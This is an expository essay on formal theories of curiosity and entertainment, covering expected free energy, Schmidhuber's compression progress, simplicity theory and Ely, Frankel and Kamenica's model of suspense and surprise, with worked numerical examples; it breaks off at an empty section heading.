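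| Preferred probabilities | Friend's coin (bits) | Known fair coin (bits) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads 50%, tails 50% | 0.69 | 1.00 | Friend's coin |
| Heads 90%, tails 10% | 0.63 | 1.74 | Friend's coin |
| Heads 10%, tails 90% | 2.22 | 1.74 | Known fair coin |

An agent with no preference between heads and tails tosses the friend's coin out of curiosity alone, while one that strongly prefers tails gives up the information it would gain. If the preferred probability of tails is 90%, a tail is worth 3.17 bits more than a head. The friend's coin is less likely to land tails by 0.25, so choosing it would lose 0.79 bits of expected value and gain 0.311 bits of information. The agent stops choosing the friend's coin when the preferred probability of tails passes about 70%. Its preferences thus determine how much information it must gain to accept a lower chance of the outcome it wants.

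### The origin of the epistemic term

Supporters often present this curiosity as a consequence of minimising free energy, in contrast to the exploration bonuses that engineers add to other agents by hand. Millidge and colleagues dispute the derivation. They ask what variational free energy would look like if one kept its form and simply applied it to a future time, averaging over observations the agent hasn't made yet. They call the result the free energy of the future:

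FEF(π) = E[log₂ Q(s | o) − log₂ p̃(o, s)]

The free energy of the future differs from expected free energy only in its first term, which contains the agent's beliefs after the observation instead of before. Millidge and colleagues split it into accuracy and complexity, where information gain appears as a penalty, and conclude that an agent minimising it would explore as little as possible. In the coin example, where the observer updates exactly, the accuracy part cancels this penalty. If the agent has no preference between heads and tails, both coins score 1 bit, so it has no reason to choose the informative one.

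Subtracting the information gain from the free energy of the future gives exactly the expected free energy, so the curiosity is there by construction. Variational free energy was justified as an upper bound on surprisal, but expected free energy is not such a bound. With exact updating, it is lower than the expected surprisal of future observations under the agent's preferences, and the gap grows with how much the agent expects to learn. This doesn't make expected free energy a bad objective, but it removes an argument that every surprise-minimiser must be curious. *Curious Inferences* shares three of its four authors with this critique, yet it describes the epistemic terms as arising naturally from the mathematics.

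Millidge and colleagues propose a replacement, the divergence between the future an agent predicts and the future it wants. It has the same epistemic term, plus one that favours states whose observations are hard to predict. They see the extra term as further encouragement to explore, but it can have the opposite effect. If the agent has no preference between heads and tails, the friend's coin scores 0.19 bits and the known fair coin scores 0, because a fair coin produces exactly the even mixture the agent wants. The agent minimises this score, so it would choose the fair coin every time, even though it can learn nothing from that coin.

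### Play as unexpectedly fast learning

None of these formulas includes enjoyment. Andersen, Kiverstein and colleagues (2021), in *Play in Predictive Minds*, try to fill this gap with an account of play in children and adults. They propose that when people have no pressing demands, they deliberately seek out or create surprising situations so that they can resolve the surprise. On this account, people aim for a moderate level of complexity, and play feels good because they are reducing prediction error faster than they expected to.

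In simplified form, the pleasure is the actual fall in error minus the expected fall. Suppose someone watching the hidden-rule channel expects her log loss to drop by 0.1 bits in the next minute, and it drops by 0.4. She enjoys the surplus of 0.3 bits. If she comes to expect drops of 0.4, the same progress no longer gives her pleasure. Mark Miller, one of Andersen's co-authors, described the idea to Big Think as chasing slopes, because people look for situations where error is falling rather than ones where it is already low. This also gives them a motive to leave a dark room, where error is low but not falling.

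The evidence for this account is mostly its fit with earlier findings. *Mastering uncertainty* (Deterding, Andersen and colleagues, 2022) applies it to video games and cites many studies in which interest, enjoyment or persistence peaked at medium levels of novelty, complexity or difficulty. The theory predicts this peak because easy tasks leave little error to reduce and impossible tasks leave error that no one can reduce. But other theories predict it too. In the psychologist John Atkinson's model of achievement, the appeal of a challenge is proportional to the chance of success multiplied by the chance of failure, since harder successes bring more pride. That product is highest at an even chance of success, where it is 0.25, and falls to 0.09 at a 90% chance.

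Deterding and colleagues look for better evidence in games at the extremes of difficulty. Idle games present almost no challenge, and "Soulslike" games make even skilled players fail repeatedly, yet both are popular. Deterding and colleagues argue that both kinds regularly let players reduce uncertainty faster than expected. This is suggestive, but people may like these games for other reasons. A theory that covers easy, medium and very hard games also needs an independent measure of what players expected. Without one, it is open to the charge of triviality that Sun and Firestone brought against self-prediction. A sharper test would give two groups the same rate of improvement but different expectations about it, and compare how much fun they had.

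Players of these games are mostly uncertain about whether they will reach a goal they have set. A player who expects to clear a room of monsters and dies has made a prediction error, but only because the prediction was about reaching that goal. So for this kind of play, the account mixes learning with task performance, although someone who only wants to work out a pattern could enjoy seeing their prediction error fall without having such a goal.

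### Agents that minimise surprise

*Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2024) compares an agent that avoids surprise, based on a 2021 method by Berseth and colleagues, with one that seeks it. Each agent keeps running statistics of the situations it has met in the current episode and uses them to assign a probability to the next one. The surprise-seeking agent's reward is the surprisal of that next situation, and the surprise-avoiding agent's reward is the negative of that number. The game's score is not part of either reward.

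The surprise-minimiser did well in unpredictable environments. In Tetris, where blocks keep falling whatever the player does, it learned to survive for the full 200 steps. In a game with butterflies moving randomly around a grid, it learned to catch them, because a caught butterfly can't cause more surprises. But in a motionless maze it stood still, much as the dark-room argument predicts for an agent with no built-in expectations about its life. The surprise-maximiser found the maze's exit and learned to avoid catching butterflies.

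Hugessen and colleagues then built an agent that chooses between the two rewards at the start of each episode. To decide which is working better, it uses this score:

score = |H(agent) − H(random)| / H(random)

H(agent) is the entropy of the situations the agent met during the episode, and H(random) is the same entropy for an agent that acts at random in the same game. If random play gives 10 bits, an agent that lowers this to 4 scores 0.6, and one that raises it to 12 scores 0.2. The agent therefore settles on either lowering or raising entropy, whichever gives it more control over its surroundings, but still occasionally tries the other.

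The agent sought surprise in the mazes and avoided it in Tetris, where training an agent to avoid surprise produced better play than rewarding it for playing well. On a large butterfly grid, it avoided surprise and caught more than half the butterflies. But on a small grid, seeking and avoiding surprise changed the entropy by about the same amount, and the agent settled on seeking it. This was the wrong choice for the task, since even a random agent catches most of the butterflies there. The result is hard to reconcile with Hugessen and colleagues' claim that their agent earned high task rewards in all the environments they designed as demonstrations.

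They also tried five simplified Atari games that they hadn't picked for their level of entropy. In Freeway and Breakout, the switching agent did about as well as an agent trained on the score. In Seaquest, Space Invaders and Asterix, control over entropy had little to do with the score, because an agent trained to win met about as much entropy as one acting at random. In a version of Freeway played from screen images, the switching agent did better than the pure surprise-maximiser, and the surprise-minimiser scored zero. Each result averages only five training runs, and all the games are simple.

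### With and without preferences

The rewards in these experiments contain no preferences, and neither does the epistemic half of expected free energy. The friend's coin offers 0.311 bits of information whether an agent wants heads, wants tails or doesn't care, because the calculation uses hypotheses and their probabilities but no goal.

The full objective does need p̃. A designer can make it flat, as in the first row of the coin table, so that the pragmatic term is the same for every action and only curiosity affects the choice. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* describes a laboratory task where this might be reasonable, because people judging which way a cloud of dots is drifting have no reason to prefer either direction. Outside the laboratory, creatures have to find food, and an agent with flat preferences would not prefer eating to starving if it learned equally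 much from both. Any p̃ that isn't flat ranks some observations above others. If the designer ranks them by a game's score, task performance is part of the formula.

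## Interestingness as progress in prediction or compression

In Schmidhuber's theory of interest, an agent stores everything it has seen and keeps looking for a shorter way to encode it. Whenever it finds one, it receives a reward equal to the number of bits saved, so the theory needs no list of preferred observations.

Prediction and compression are closely related. An agent with a good predictive model can store its history in less space, because it only has to record the model and a correction wherever the model is wrong. Schmidhuber's example is Newton's law of gravity, which takes a few symbols to state and shortens the record of every falling apple. He reserves the word "discovery" for unusually large reductions in length.

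### Beauty and its rate of change

The theory treats beauty and interest as different quantities. Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, defines the beauty of some data D to an observer at time t as minus the number of bits the observer needs to encode them:

B(D, t) = −(bits needed to encode D at time t)

Interestingness is the rate at which beauty grows while the data stay the same:

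I(D, t) = dB(D, t)/dt

The 2008 paper leaves out the minus sign, but its examples only make sense with it. A face close to the average of the faces someone has seen takes few extra bits to encode, so the paper counts it as beautiful.

Suppose someone writes down 1,000 symbols from the hidden-rule channel. At first they look random to her and take 1,000 bits to store, so their beauty is −1,000. Then she finds the rule. She can store it in, say, 46 bits, add 4 bits for the first four symbols, and rebuild the rest, so the beauty rises to −50. If this took her ten minutes, the sequence's interestingness averaged 95 bits per minute over that time. Afterward its beauty stays at −50, the highest it will reach for her, but its interestingness is zero, so it bores her.

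For an agent that learns in steps, the intrinsic reward is a difference:

reward = C(old model, history) − C(new model, history)

C(model, history) = length of the model + its log loss on the history

Both models have to encode the same history. Otherwise, if an agent switched from the static to the clock, its log loss would fall from 1 bit per symbol to 0, and it would be rewarded without having learned anything. The table shows the reward after 1,000 symbols of each channel for an agent that already has a 15-bit model of the clock.

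| Channel | Old code (bits) | New code (bits) | Reward (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock, already known | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Static | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Hidden rule, when the agent finds it | 1,000 | 50 | 950 |
| Hidden rule, another 1,000 symbols later | 50 | 50 | 0 |

The score has to count the model's own length as well as log loss. Otherwise, an agent could memorise the 1,000 symbols of static, "predict" them perfectly and be credited with saving 1,000 bits. The memorised copy is itself 1,000 bits long, so the actual saving is zero. Counting length also stops the agent from adopting rules too early, because after 30 symbols a 50-bit description of the hidden rule is longer than the data it explains.

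The formula also has some odd consequences. An agent that finds the hidden rule after 100 symbols earns 50 bits, while one that finds it after 10,000 earns 9,950, so an agent that could choose would earn more by collecting data before looking for the rule. A newcomer to the clock would earn 985 bits for noticing that it alternates, which is more than the reward for the hidden rule, even though the alternation is easy to spot. This happens because the reward measures how much data a regularity accounts for. The difficulty of finding it matters only because an agent may find several easy patterns in the time one hard pattern takes.

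In one variant, Schmidhuber adds the logarithm of the model's running time to its length, so doubling a model's speed counts as much as shortening it by one bit. This matters because all agents have limited computing power.

Testing two models on an entire life history takes a lot of computation, so the systems that Schmidhuber and his colleagues built in the 1990s used shortcuts. In one from 1991, a neural network predicted the agent's observations, and a second network learned to predict how much the first would change. Static produces widely varying errors, but they hardly change the first network in the long run, so the second learns to predict no progress there. An agent can also learn where to find patterns it has never encountered. Schmidhuber imagines a world where each red box contains a new, easily learnable pattern and the blue boxes contain noise, so the agent only has to learn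 to open the next red box.

### Information gain, learning progress and compression progress

Information gain and compression progress can differ. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed, and the first toss lands tails. The observer learns that the coin is fair, which is 1 bit of information. Storing the toss took 2 bits under her old model. Under her new model it takes 1 bit, plus another bit to specify which coin it is. The total is still 2 bits, so she has made no compression progress.

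The same is true of anyone who starts with a complete list of hypotheses and updates exactly by Bayes' rule, because a weighted mixture of all the hypotheses was already the best code for the data. Schaul, Pape and colleagues make a related point in *Coherence Progress*. An ideal compressor always finds the shortest program, so it can't improve and never makes learning progress. Compression progress is therefore a reward for limited learners, who can go back over old data and find something they had missed. Schmidhuber counts this as one of two ways to have fun; the other is to get new data.

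In *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007) reward a robot for learning progress, defined as the fall in its average prediction error over time. A robot could seem to improve just by moving from an unpredictable activity to an easily predicted one, so they divide what the robot can do and sense into regions and compare errors only within a region.

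| | What it compares | Loss it needs | Counts the model's length? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | Beliefs before and after an observation | None, but it needs probabilities for every hypothesis | No |
| Learning progress | Average error earlier and later | Any the designer chooses | No |
| Compression progress | Code length of the same history under two models | Log loss | Yes |

These measures can give very different amounts. An agent that initially thinks the third channel is equally likely to be static or to follow the hidden rule can gain at most 1 bit of information about which it is, however long it watches. An agent that had never considered the rule makes 950 bits of compression progress when it discovers the rule in 1,000 symbols. Its learning progress is 1 bit per symbol under log loss, or a drop from 50% to 0% if the loss is the error rate.

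Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, agree that none of the three measures includes the others. They add that learning progress is only as good a measure of interest as the loss function behind it, and that many loss functions are too poor to support open-ended learning. Using log loss on everything the agent sees is fairly neutral, but it is still a choice to treat every bit of the history as equally worth saving.

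### Pseudorandom data

Looks (2010) reported Steve Rayhawk's objection to that choice in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*. A pseudorandom number generator is a short program that turns a random starting number, the seed, into a longer sequence that looks random. Suppose it generates two million bits from a seed of a million bits. An agent that sees only the output can't find any pattern and has to store all two million bits. If the agent is then shown the seed, it can replace the sequence with the seed and the generator program, which saves nearly a million bits. This can be repeated with new seeds indefinitely, and longer seeds can make the saving as large as one likes, but hardly anyone would enjoy watching the process.

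Looks points out that the objection doesn't apply to an agent with unlimited computing time, because such an agent doesn't need the seed. It can keep the first million or so bits of the output and write a short program that tries every possible seed until one reproduces them. This description is about as long as the one that contains the seed, so seeing the seed doesn't let the agent compress the output any further.

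But trying every seed would take around 2 to the power of a million steps. Looks estimates that if the penalty for running time is logarithmic, learning the seed saves only about log n bits for a seed of n bits. That estimate seems too low for the variant in which halving the running time is worth one bit. The search program would then count n bits for the stored output and roughly n more for its running time, about the same as storing the raw sequence, so learning the seed would again save about n bits. In either case, as Looks says, the theory is meant for agents with limited resources, which are the agents the objection applies to.

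This holds for more than one generator. In *Re: Perfect compression and true randomness* (2001), a message to a cryptography mailing list, David Wagner observed that perfect compression would require at least breaking every cryptosystem in existence. His example was a long file made by encrypting 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on with a secret key. Every such file has a pattern that a limited agent can't see until someone tells it the key.

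Codebreakers who find a key are usually thrilled by working it out or by what the message says, yet an agent that is simply handed one key after another earns the same reward. Looks proposes weighting the data, with zero weight for sequences like these and higher weights for data such as books and human faces. He calls this less elegant but perhaps more practical. It would probably work, but someone would have to decide in advance which data are worth compressing, because the formula alone doesn't determine that.

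### A joke heard twice

Schmidhuber also applies the theory to jokes. The New Atlantis (2009) reported that he opened a talk about it with a joke in which prisoners facing death are asked for their last wishes. The German wants to give a speech, and the Englishman wants to be executed before the German. In Schmidhuber's account, a comedian combines familiar ideas so that the whole has a shorter description than the parts taken separately. The German's wish and the Englishman's seem unrelated until the listener sees that the first explains the second. On a second hearing, the listener already has the short description, so the joke allows no further compression and is no longer funny.

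That fits most people's experience of repeated jokes, but the number of bits saved seems to be a poor measure of how funny something is. A joke of 200 letters takes a few hundred bits to store under a good model of English, so getting the point can't save more than that on the joke itself. Someone who notices that a list of 1,000 names is in alphabetical order saves about 8,500 bits, because she no longer needs to record their order, but nobody finds the list funny.

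A defender could say that the joke also makes other memories more compressible, such as memories of tedious speeches. Schmidhuber says something similar about art, that people may feel the progress without knowing which of their memories became more compressible. This may be true, but then the reward can't be calculated, and the theory no longer predicts which of two jokes is funnier.

Schmidhuber learned to juggle three balls as an adult and saw himself grinning in the mirror whenever he made progress. He attributes the grin to the new regularities in what he was seeing. But he made progress by keeping the balls in the air for longer, which was also his goal, so we can't tell from this example whether he enjoyed the compression or the success.

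### A favourite piece of music

Schmidhuber applies the theory to choosing which song to listen to next. He says it should contain something new to the listener but be familiar enough for her to pick it up quickly. A song she has just heard ten times in a row is too predictable, and one whose rhythm and harmony are too strange will sound to her like noise. He also uses the theory to explain why Arnold Schoenberg's twelve-tone music appeals mostly to people who have learned its principles, since its structure is too complicated for others to detect.

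This account plausibly explains why people tire of songs, but it has more trouble explaining why someone still loves a piece after thirty years, when she knows every note. Her model of the piece stopped improving long ago, so its interestingness to her is zero. The piece is still beautiful by Schmidhuber's definition, but the agent in his theory gets no reward for beauty. His 2007 paper *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention* informally states the aim as "maximize the first derivative of subjective beauty", and an agent with only that aim would never replay anything it knew perfectly.

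Schmidhuber could say that a listener who replays a familiar piece does so for other reasons. He explicitly excludes the pleasure of a song that reminds someone of a first kiss, because the song then matters for an external reward. The listener may also know the piece less well than she thinks. Schaul and colleagues note that an imperfect observer forgets patterns, which can make old observations interesting again. A good performance may contain details she had never noticed. These explanations surely cover some cases, but not that of a listener who looks forward to exactly the bar she remembers.

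Looks suggests that what people enjoy also depends on how they discount future rewards. People tend to discount hyperbolically, which means that a reward r at a delay t is worth about r/(1 + t) to them now. Suppose a listener can get a 60-bit insight in 5 minutes by skipping ahead, or a 100-bit insight in 11 minutes by listening properly. The first is worth 60/6 = 10 and the second 100/12 = 8.3, so she skips ahead. Half an hour earlier, she would have valued them at 1.7 and 2.4 and planned to listen properly. Looks therefore expects people to prefer works that limit how fast they can use up the compression progress, even if the total is smaller. This may help to explain why people sit through concerts, though not why they go to hear the same symphony again.

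Schaul and colleagues instead measure the interest of data without reference to a learner. They split a history in two and measure how much shorter the parts are when compressed together than when compressed separately. The history's coherence is the average of this difference over different ways of splitting it. A new observation's interest, which they call coherence progress, is the amount by which it raises this average, so an unrelated random file has no interest.

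Each exact repeat is half as interesting as the one before. For a random 1,000-bit string, the second copy adds 500 bits of coherence, the third 250 and the fourth 125. This matches the way people tire of a song. But the first copy adds 0 bits because there is nothing yet for it to cohere with, so by this measure a joke unrelated to anything else is more interesting on the second hearing than on the first.

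On ordinary text, the results look more natural. The researchers had a program build a collection from the 50 longest Wikipedia articles about animals by repeatedly adding the article with the highest coherence progress. Starting from "Human", it chose "Chimpanzee", "Hippopotamus", "Jaguar" and "Leopard", and it never chose a repeat, a blank page or a scrambled article. The researchers considered the results arguably in line with human judgement, but they didn't test this with human participants.

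### Simpler than expected

Jean-Louis Dessalles, a French cognitive scientist, also bases interest on description length, but without any learning. In *Algorithmic Simplicity and Relevance* (2013), he proposes that a situation is interesting when it is simpler to describe than to generate:

unexpectedness = generation complexity − description complexity

Generation complexity is the number of bits the observer thinks the world needed to produce the situation. Description complexity is the number of bits the observer needs to pick it out. In a lottery that draws 6 numbers from 49, any result takes 23.7 bits to generate, because there are about 14 million possibilities. Most results take about as many bits to describe. But 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 can be described very briefly as "the first six numbers", so that draw would be highly unexpected, and people would talk about it for years.

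Surprisal gives every lottery draw the same 23.7 bits, so it can't explain why one draw is more exciting than another. Compression progress does a little better, since the record of the exciting draw gets shorter by up to 20 bits, but that saving is trivial, and the draw teaches nobody anything about the lottery. Simplicity theory suits coincidences and news, which people enjoy without learning a general rule from them. It also explains why nearby events matter more. In a city of 1,024 streets, specifying a random street takes 10 bits, but specifying one's own takes hardly any, so a fire on one's own street is about 10 bits more unexpected than a fire elsewhere.

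The theory also handles the pseudorandom sequences fairly well. An observer who knows that a generator with an n-bit seed produced the data will think that they took n bits to generate. Describing them also takes n bits, so they are not unexpected at all. They would be interesting only the first time, when the observer still believed that they were static. The theory's weakness is the hidden-rule channel. Once an observer accepts that some rule generates the symbols, the expected generation complexity falls, and so does the unexpectedness, even if she hasn't found the rule yet. But someone can be absorbed in a puzzle that she knows has a solution before she has been able to simplify it.

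### Interest as expected progress

An agent receives Schmidhuber's reward after the learning is over, so the reward alone can't determine what the agent should study next. People call something interesting when they feel there is more to find out. Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore define interestingness as a forecast, worded in the slides for the version titled *Position* as "the expected future compression progress under further engagement".

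Herrmann and Schmidhuber give several reasons why it is difficult for an agent to learn such forecasts from experience. What counts as interesting changes as the agent learns. Finding out how much progress a topic would have brought may take a full round of training. And when a model improves after training on a large batch of data, it is hard to tell which items were responsible. Herrmann and Schmidhuber instead ask whether the record of past progress, with no information about the content, can predict future progress.

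To answer this, they use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. Time-bounded complexity is the length of the shortest program that does so within a given number of steps. For example, a program with very little time can print the first million digits of π only if it has stored them, which takes about 3.3 million bits. With more time, a short program can calculate them. If the length of the shortest program is plotted against the time allowed, the curve falls in discrete drops, each of which is a breakthrough. An agent that only looks for statistical regularities will never find that short program, because the digits look random to it.

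Two older concepts describe such curves. Logical depth, from the physicist Charles Bennett, is high when the curve is still falling after very long running times. None of the three channels is deep, because the best program for the static just prints it, and the clock and the hidden rule have short programs that run quickly. Sophistication is the length of the part of the shortest description that captures structure rather than noise. If a coin lands heads nine times in ten, 1,000 tosses take about 470 bits to record, but only the few bits that encode the bias count towards sophistication. The original reward uses neither concept, so a newcomer can get more reward from the clock than from the hidden rule.

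### How fast hope should fade

Herrmann and Schmidhuber imagine an agent that has followed part of a curve and wants to know whether it will drop again. They find that the best predictor is the stagnation length, meaning how far the agent has searched since the last drop. The chance of another drop, and the progress the agent should expect, both fall exponentially with it:

chance of another breakthrough ≈ 2^−(stagnation length)

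The stagnation length is measured in bits. If the last breakthrough came with a 60-bit model, and the agent has since searched models of up to 100 bits without success, the stagnation length is 40 and the chance is about one in a trillion. The proof allows for a correction factor equal to some power of the string's length. For a 1,000-bit string, a correction factor of a million would raise the chance to one in a million, so the result constrains long stagnations much more than short ones.

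The proof converts bits into running time with the Busy Beaver function, which gives the longest time a program of a given length can run before it halts. This function grows faster than any function a computer can calculate, so the exponential fall isn't a fall per minute or per day. Herrmann and Schmidhuber use the Busy Beaver function because it doesn't depend on the choice of computer, but they acknowledge that most of the running times involved are physically impossible.

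The forecast also depends on how the agent assumes its data were generated. The *length prior* treats the data as if they had been typed at random. The *algorithmic prior* treats them as the output of a randomly typed program, which makes simple patterns common. The *speed prior* also penalises programs that take a long time to run.

| Prior | Chance of another breakthrough | Expected final length if there is one |
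|---|---|---|
| Length | Very small | 498 bits |
| Algorithmic | About 400 times higher | 300 bits |
| Speed | Practically zero | 300 bits |

A breakthrough is about 400 times as likely under the algorithmic prior as under the length prior and saves 200 bits instead of 2, so the agent should expect about 40,000 times as much progress. Under the speed prior, expected progress is so low because a fast program would already have found any shorter description that existed. Herrmann and Schmidhuber consider this low expectation partly an artefact of the extreme running times in the proof.

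They tested whether the pattern holds at realistic running times by running every program up to a certain length on three simple systems that can each, in principle, carry out any computation. They ran about 120 million programs for 2-tag systems, which repeatedly rewrite a string of letters; 34 million for Rule 110, in which each cell in a row changes according to its neighbours; and 2.3 billion for Brainfuck, a programming language with eight instructions, of which they used seven. Each program could run for up to 100,000 steps. For every output that several programs produced, they recorded how the shortest program producing it changed as the time limit rose.

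In all three systems, the average remaining progress shrank as the time since the last progress grew, and it was again highest under the algorithmic prior. The speed prior did better than in the theory, especially for Rule 110, where no program finishes very quickly. This is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on impossible running times. However, the programs are tiny, with at most 11 instructions for Brainfuck, and the experiment searches through all of them, whereas a neural network finds only some of the available patterns. Herrmann and Schmidhuber assume that a well-calibrated system will stay close to the ideal curve, but they haven't tested this.

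Herrmann and Schmidhuber advise returning to whatever produced progress most recently. In the theory, the size and number of earlier breakthroughs hardly matter, whereas many existing systems choose topics by how large the latest progress was. They doubt that the theory is right about this in structured domains such as biology and the weather, where new regularities seem to appear at every scale. A long record of discoveries should count for something there, but none of the three priors allows for that. They also accept that an experienced agent would look at the content. It might recognise a mathematical proof and expect steady progress, or recognise noise and give up early. They regard this as choosing a better prior. That seems fair, but most of the difficulty of judging what is interesting then lies in choosing the prior.

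Even a long stagnation doesn't prove that nothing is left to find. Mathematicians worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for more than 350 years before Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s. An agent that strictly followed the exponential rule would have moved on long before then.

### Tests on people

In 2008 Schmidhuber proposed a direct test of his theory. People would try to predict sequences with learnable patterns and report how rewarding they found it. Researchers would then check whether the reward peaked when predictions were improving fastest and vanished when improvement stopped. Two studies of looking and rating are close to this test but do not fully match it.

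In *The Goldilocks Effect*, Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012) showed 7- and 8-month-old infants animated sequences in which objects appeared from behind boxes. A computer model of an ideal learner assigned each event a probability based on the events before it. The infants were more likely to look away when an event's surprisal was very low or very high than when it was moderate.

Progress theories predict this, as they predict the similar peak in studies of games. But the researchers measured how improbable each event was, not how much the infants' predictions improved, and a built-in taste for moderate surprisal would produce the same curve. Schmidhuber rejects the idea of a fixed ideal ratio between the expected and the unexpected, because in his theory the same observation becomes less interesting as the observer learns its pattern. Moderately surprising noise would distinguish the two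 explanations. An infant with a taste for moderate surprisal should keep watching it, while an infant seeking progress should lose interest.

Adults' ratings of physical scenes fit the theory less well. In *Measuring and Modeling Physical Intrinsic Motivation* (2023), Martinez, Binder and colleagues asked people how interesting they found simulated scenes of moving objects, and compared the ratings with several formal measures. The best single predictor was a reward based on prediction error, the same kind that leads an agent to a noisy television. Adding the number of collisions in the scene improved the predictions more than any other addition.

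Taken at face value, this favours plain surprise over progress. But simulated objects obey fixed laws, so a scene that is hard to predict usually has something in it to learn, and the two measures should mostly rise together. Scenes with real randomness would be a better test. The collisions are hard for both kinds of theory to explain, because people seem to like watching things crash into each other, and a count of crashes involves neither probabilities nor code lengths.

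## Suspense and surprise as measures of entertainment

A football fan watching a cup final gets information that has almost no effect on her later decisions. In *Suspense and Surprise*, Ely, Frankel and Kamenica (2015) call such information noninstrumental and propose that she enjoys how her beliefs about the result change during the match.

Information gain can't explain why a fan watches a whole match. If she thinks the teams are evenly matched, the result gives her 1 bit whether she watches for ninety minutes or reads the score. Hsiung (2023) notes that people often prefer to stay uncertain during stories, close contests and video games. Some take steps to avoid learning the outcome early.

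### Before and after the news

In the simplest version of the model there are two possible outcomes, and a spectator's belief is the probability she gives to one of them. Then

suspense = √E[(next belief − current belief)²]

surprise = |current belief − previous belief|

Here E is the average over what might happen next, so suspense is the standard deviation of the spectator's next belief. Surprise is how far her belief has just moved, measured as a difference in probability rather than as the divergence that defines Bayesian surprise. Her enjoyment is either the total suspense or the total surprise over the whole event.

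Suppose the home team has a 50% chance of winning and is about to take a penalty, which it has a 3/4 probability of scoring. A goal would raise its chance of winning to 60%, and a miss would lower it to 20%. The suspense before the kick is √(3/4 × 0.1² + 1/4 × 0.3²), or 0.17. The surprise after it is 0.1 if the penalty goes in and 0.3 if it doesn't. A record of the fan's beliefs during the match is enough to calculate her surprise but not her suspense, which also depends on outcomes that could have happened but didn't.

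### A fixed budget of variance

Weighted by their probabilities, the 60% and the 20% average 50%, which is what the fan believed before the kick. The average must match the earlier belief for anyone who updates by Bayes' rule. If she expected to believe 60%, on average, a minute later, she would already have reason to believe 60%. She may know that her belief is about to change a lot, but she can't expect it to rise or fall on average. Likewise, if readers of a mystery are rightly 90% sure that the butler did it, he must be guilty in 90% of such books.

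It follows that moves at different times are uncorrelated, so the squared moves add up, on average, to the squared distance between the first belief and the last. If the first belief is p and the last is 0 or 1, then

expected total of squared changes = p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

An even contest has a total variance of 0.25, and one with a 90% favourite has only 0.09. Ely and colleagues call this total a "budget of variance", although they count both outcomes, which doubles the figures. If the audience knows the result by the end, a designer can't change the total and can only decide how to spread it over the contest.

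Suppose an even contest ends with an immediate announcement of the winner. The belief moves by 0.5, for a squared change of 0.25. Now suppose the belief first moves to 0.75 or 0.25, for a squared change of 0.0625. From 0.75, the leader wins three times in four, moving the belief by 0.25, and loses once in four, moving it by 0.75. The expected squared change in the second step is 0.1875, so the total is still 0.25. But the expected absolute change rises from 0.5 to 0.625, with 0.25 from the first step and 0.375 from the second. The table adds a third version, in which the first step is bigger.

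| How the audience learns the winner | Squared change | Total surprise | Total suspense |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| By way of 0.75 or 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.683 |
| By way of 0.854 or 0.146 | 0.25 | 0.604 | 0.707 |

*The suspense budget* counts the squared changes in belief themselves as suspense, and concludes that no clue or reveal can add to the total the reader starts with. That conclusion is too pessimistic for the formula above, which takes a square root, so spreading the same variance over several reveals produces more suspense than one large reveal. The essay is right, though, that a reader who is sure of the ending can expect little suspense. Its example is fiction about superintelligent AI, where a seasoned reader expects the AI to win. If she is 95% sure, her budget is less than 0.05, however unpredictable the AI's individual moves are.

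### The best possible plots

An author who maximises suspense keeps the variance of the change in the reader's belief the same in every chapter. For a ten-chapter mystery in which the main suspect is equally likely to be guilty or innocent, the reader should be 66% confident of one answer after chapter 1, 85% after chapter 5 and 97% after chapter 9. In most chapters the evidence confirms what she already thinks. Occasionally a plot twist reverses her view, and the twists become rarer and larger as the book goes on. Chapter 2 has a 15% chance of a twist that cuts her confidence from 66% to 28%, while chapter 10 has a 2.6% chance of one that cuts it from 97% to zero.

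By the same formulas, about 58% of these books would contain no twist. In the model, readers of those books feel as much suspense as other readers, because a twist was always possible.

The plot that maximizes surprise differs from the one that maximizes suspense. With three chapters, the belief should first move from 0.5 to 0.25 or 0.75. It then either reaches certainty or returns to 0.5, with equal probability, and if it returns, the last chapter decides the outcome. Half of these books are settled by chapter 2 and have a total surprise of 0.5. The rest have a total of 1, so the average is 0.75. In longer books the belief should move up and down in many small steps, and total surprise can grow without limit. In the suspense-optimal plot for an even contest, by contrast, expected total surprise only approaches 1, however long the book is.

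Ely and colleagues liken suspense-optimal plots to football, in which a goal is always possible but rarely comes, and surprise-optimal plots to basketball, in which every possession shifts the odds a little. They also calculate that the surprise-optimal plot has close to the maximum suspense, while the suspense-optimal plot falls well short of the maximum surprise. The surprise-optimal plot is therefore the better starting point for a designer who wants both.

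However, the author of the surprising books must be willing to publish the dull half. If she published only the exciting ones, readers would learn to expect a return to 0.5, and the return would no longer surprise them. A fan who records matches and asks friends which are worth watching has the same problem. An author who maximizes suspense doesn't have to publish dull books, because every version of the optimal plot is equally suspenseful. Sport largely avoids the problem because a team that is winning easily doesn't want to make the match closer.

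Some of the model's implications are harder to accept. If one team wins 70% of its games against another, the most exciting series is the best of 5. At 60% it is the best of 23, and at 51% the best of 2,499. Every extra period adds enjoyment in the model unless the designer also counts the audience's time against it, as Ely and colleagues suggest. They also prove that when two rivals compete in a fixed set of independent contests, the order of the contests doesn't affect expected suspense or surprise. A game show that triples the points in its final round would therefore be no more exciting overall than one that triples them in its first, though television producers presumably think it would be.

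In this model, spoilers are the worst case for an audience, because learning everything at once gives the least possible suspense and surprise. Ely and colleagues acknowledge a 2011 study by Christenfeld and Leavitt in which readers preferred spoiled stories. But the preference appeared only when the experimenters announced the spoiler separately, not when they worked it into the text, so the readers may have been responding to what they thought the experimenters wanted.

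### Suspense in a card game

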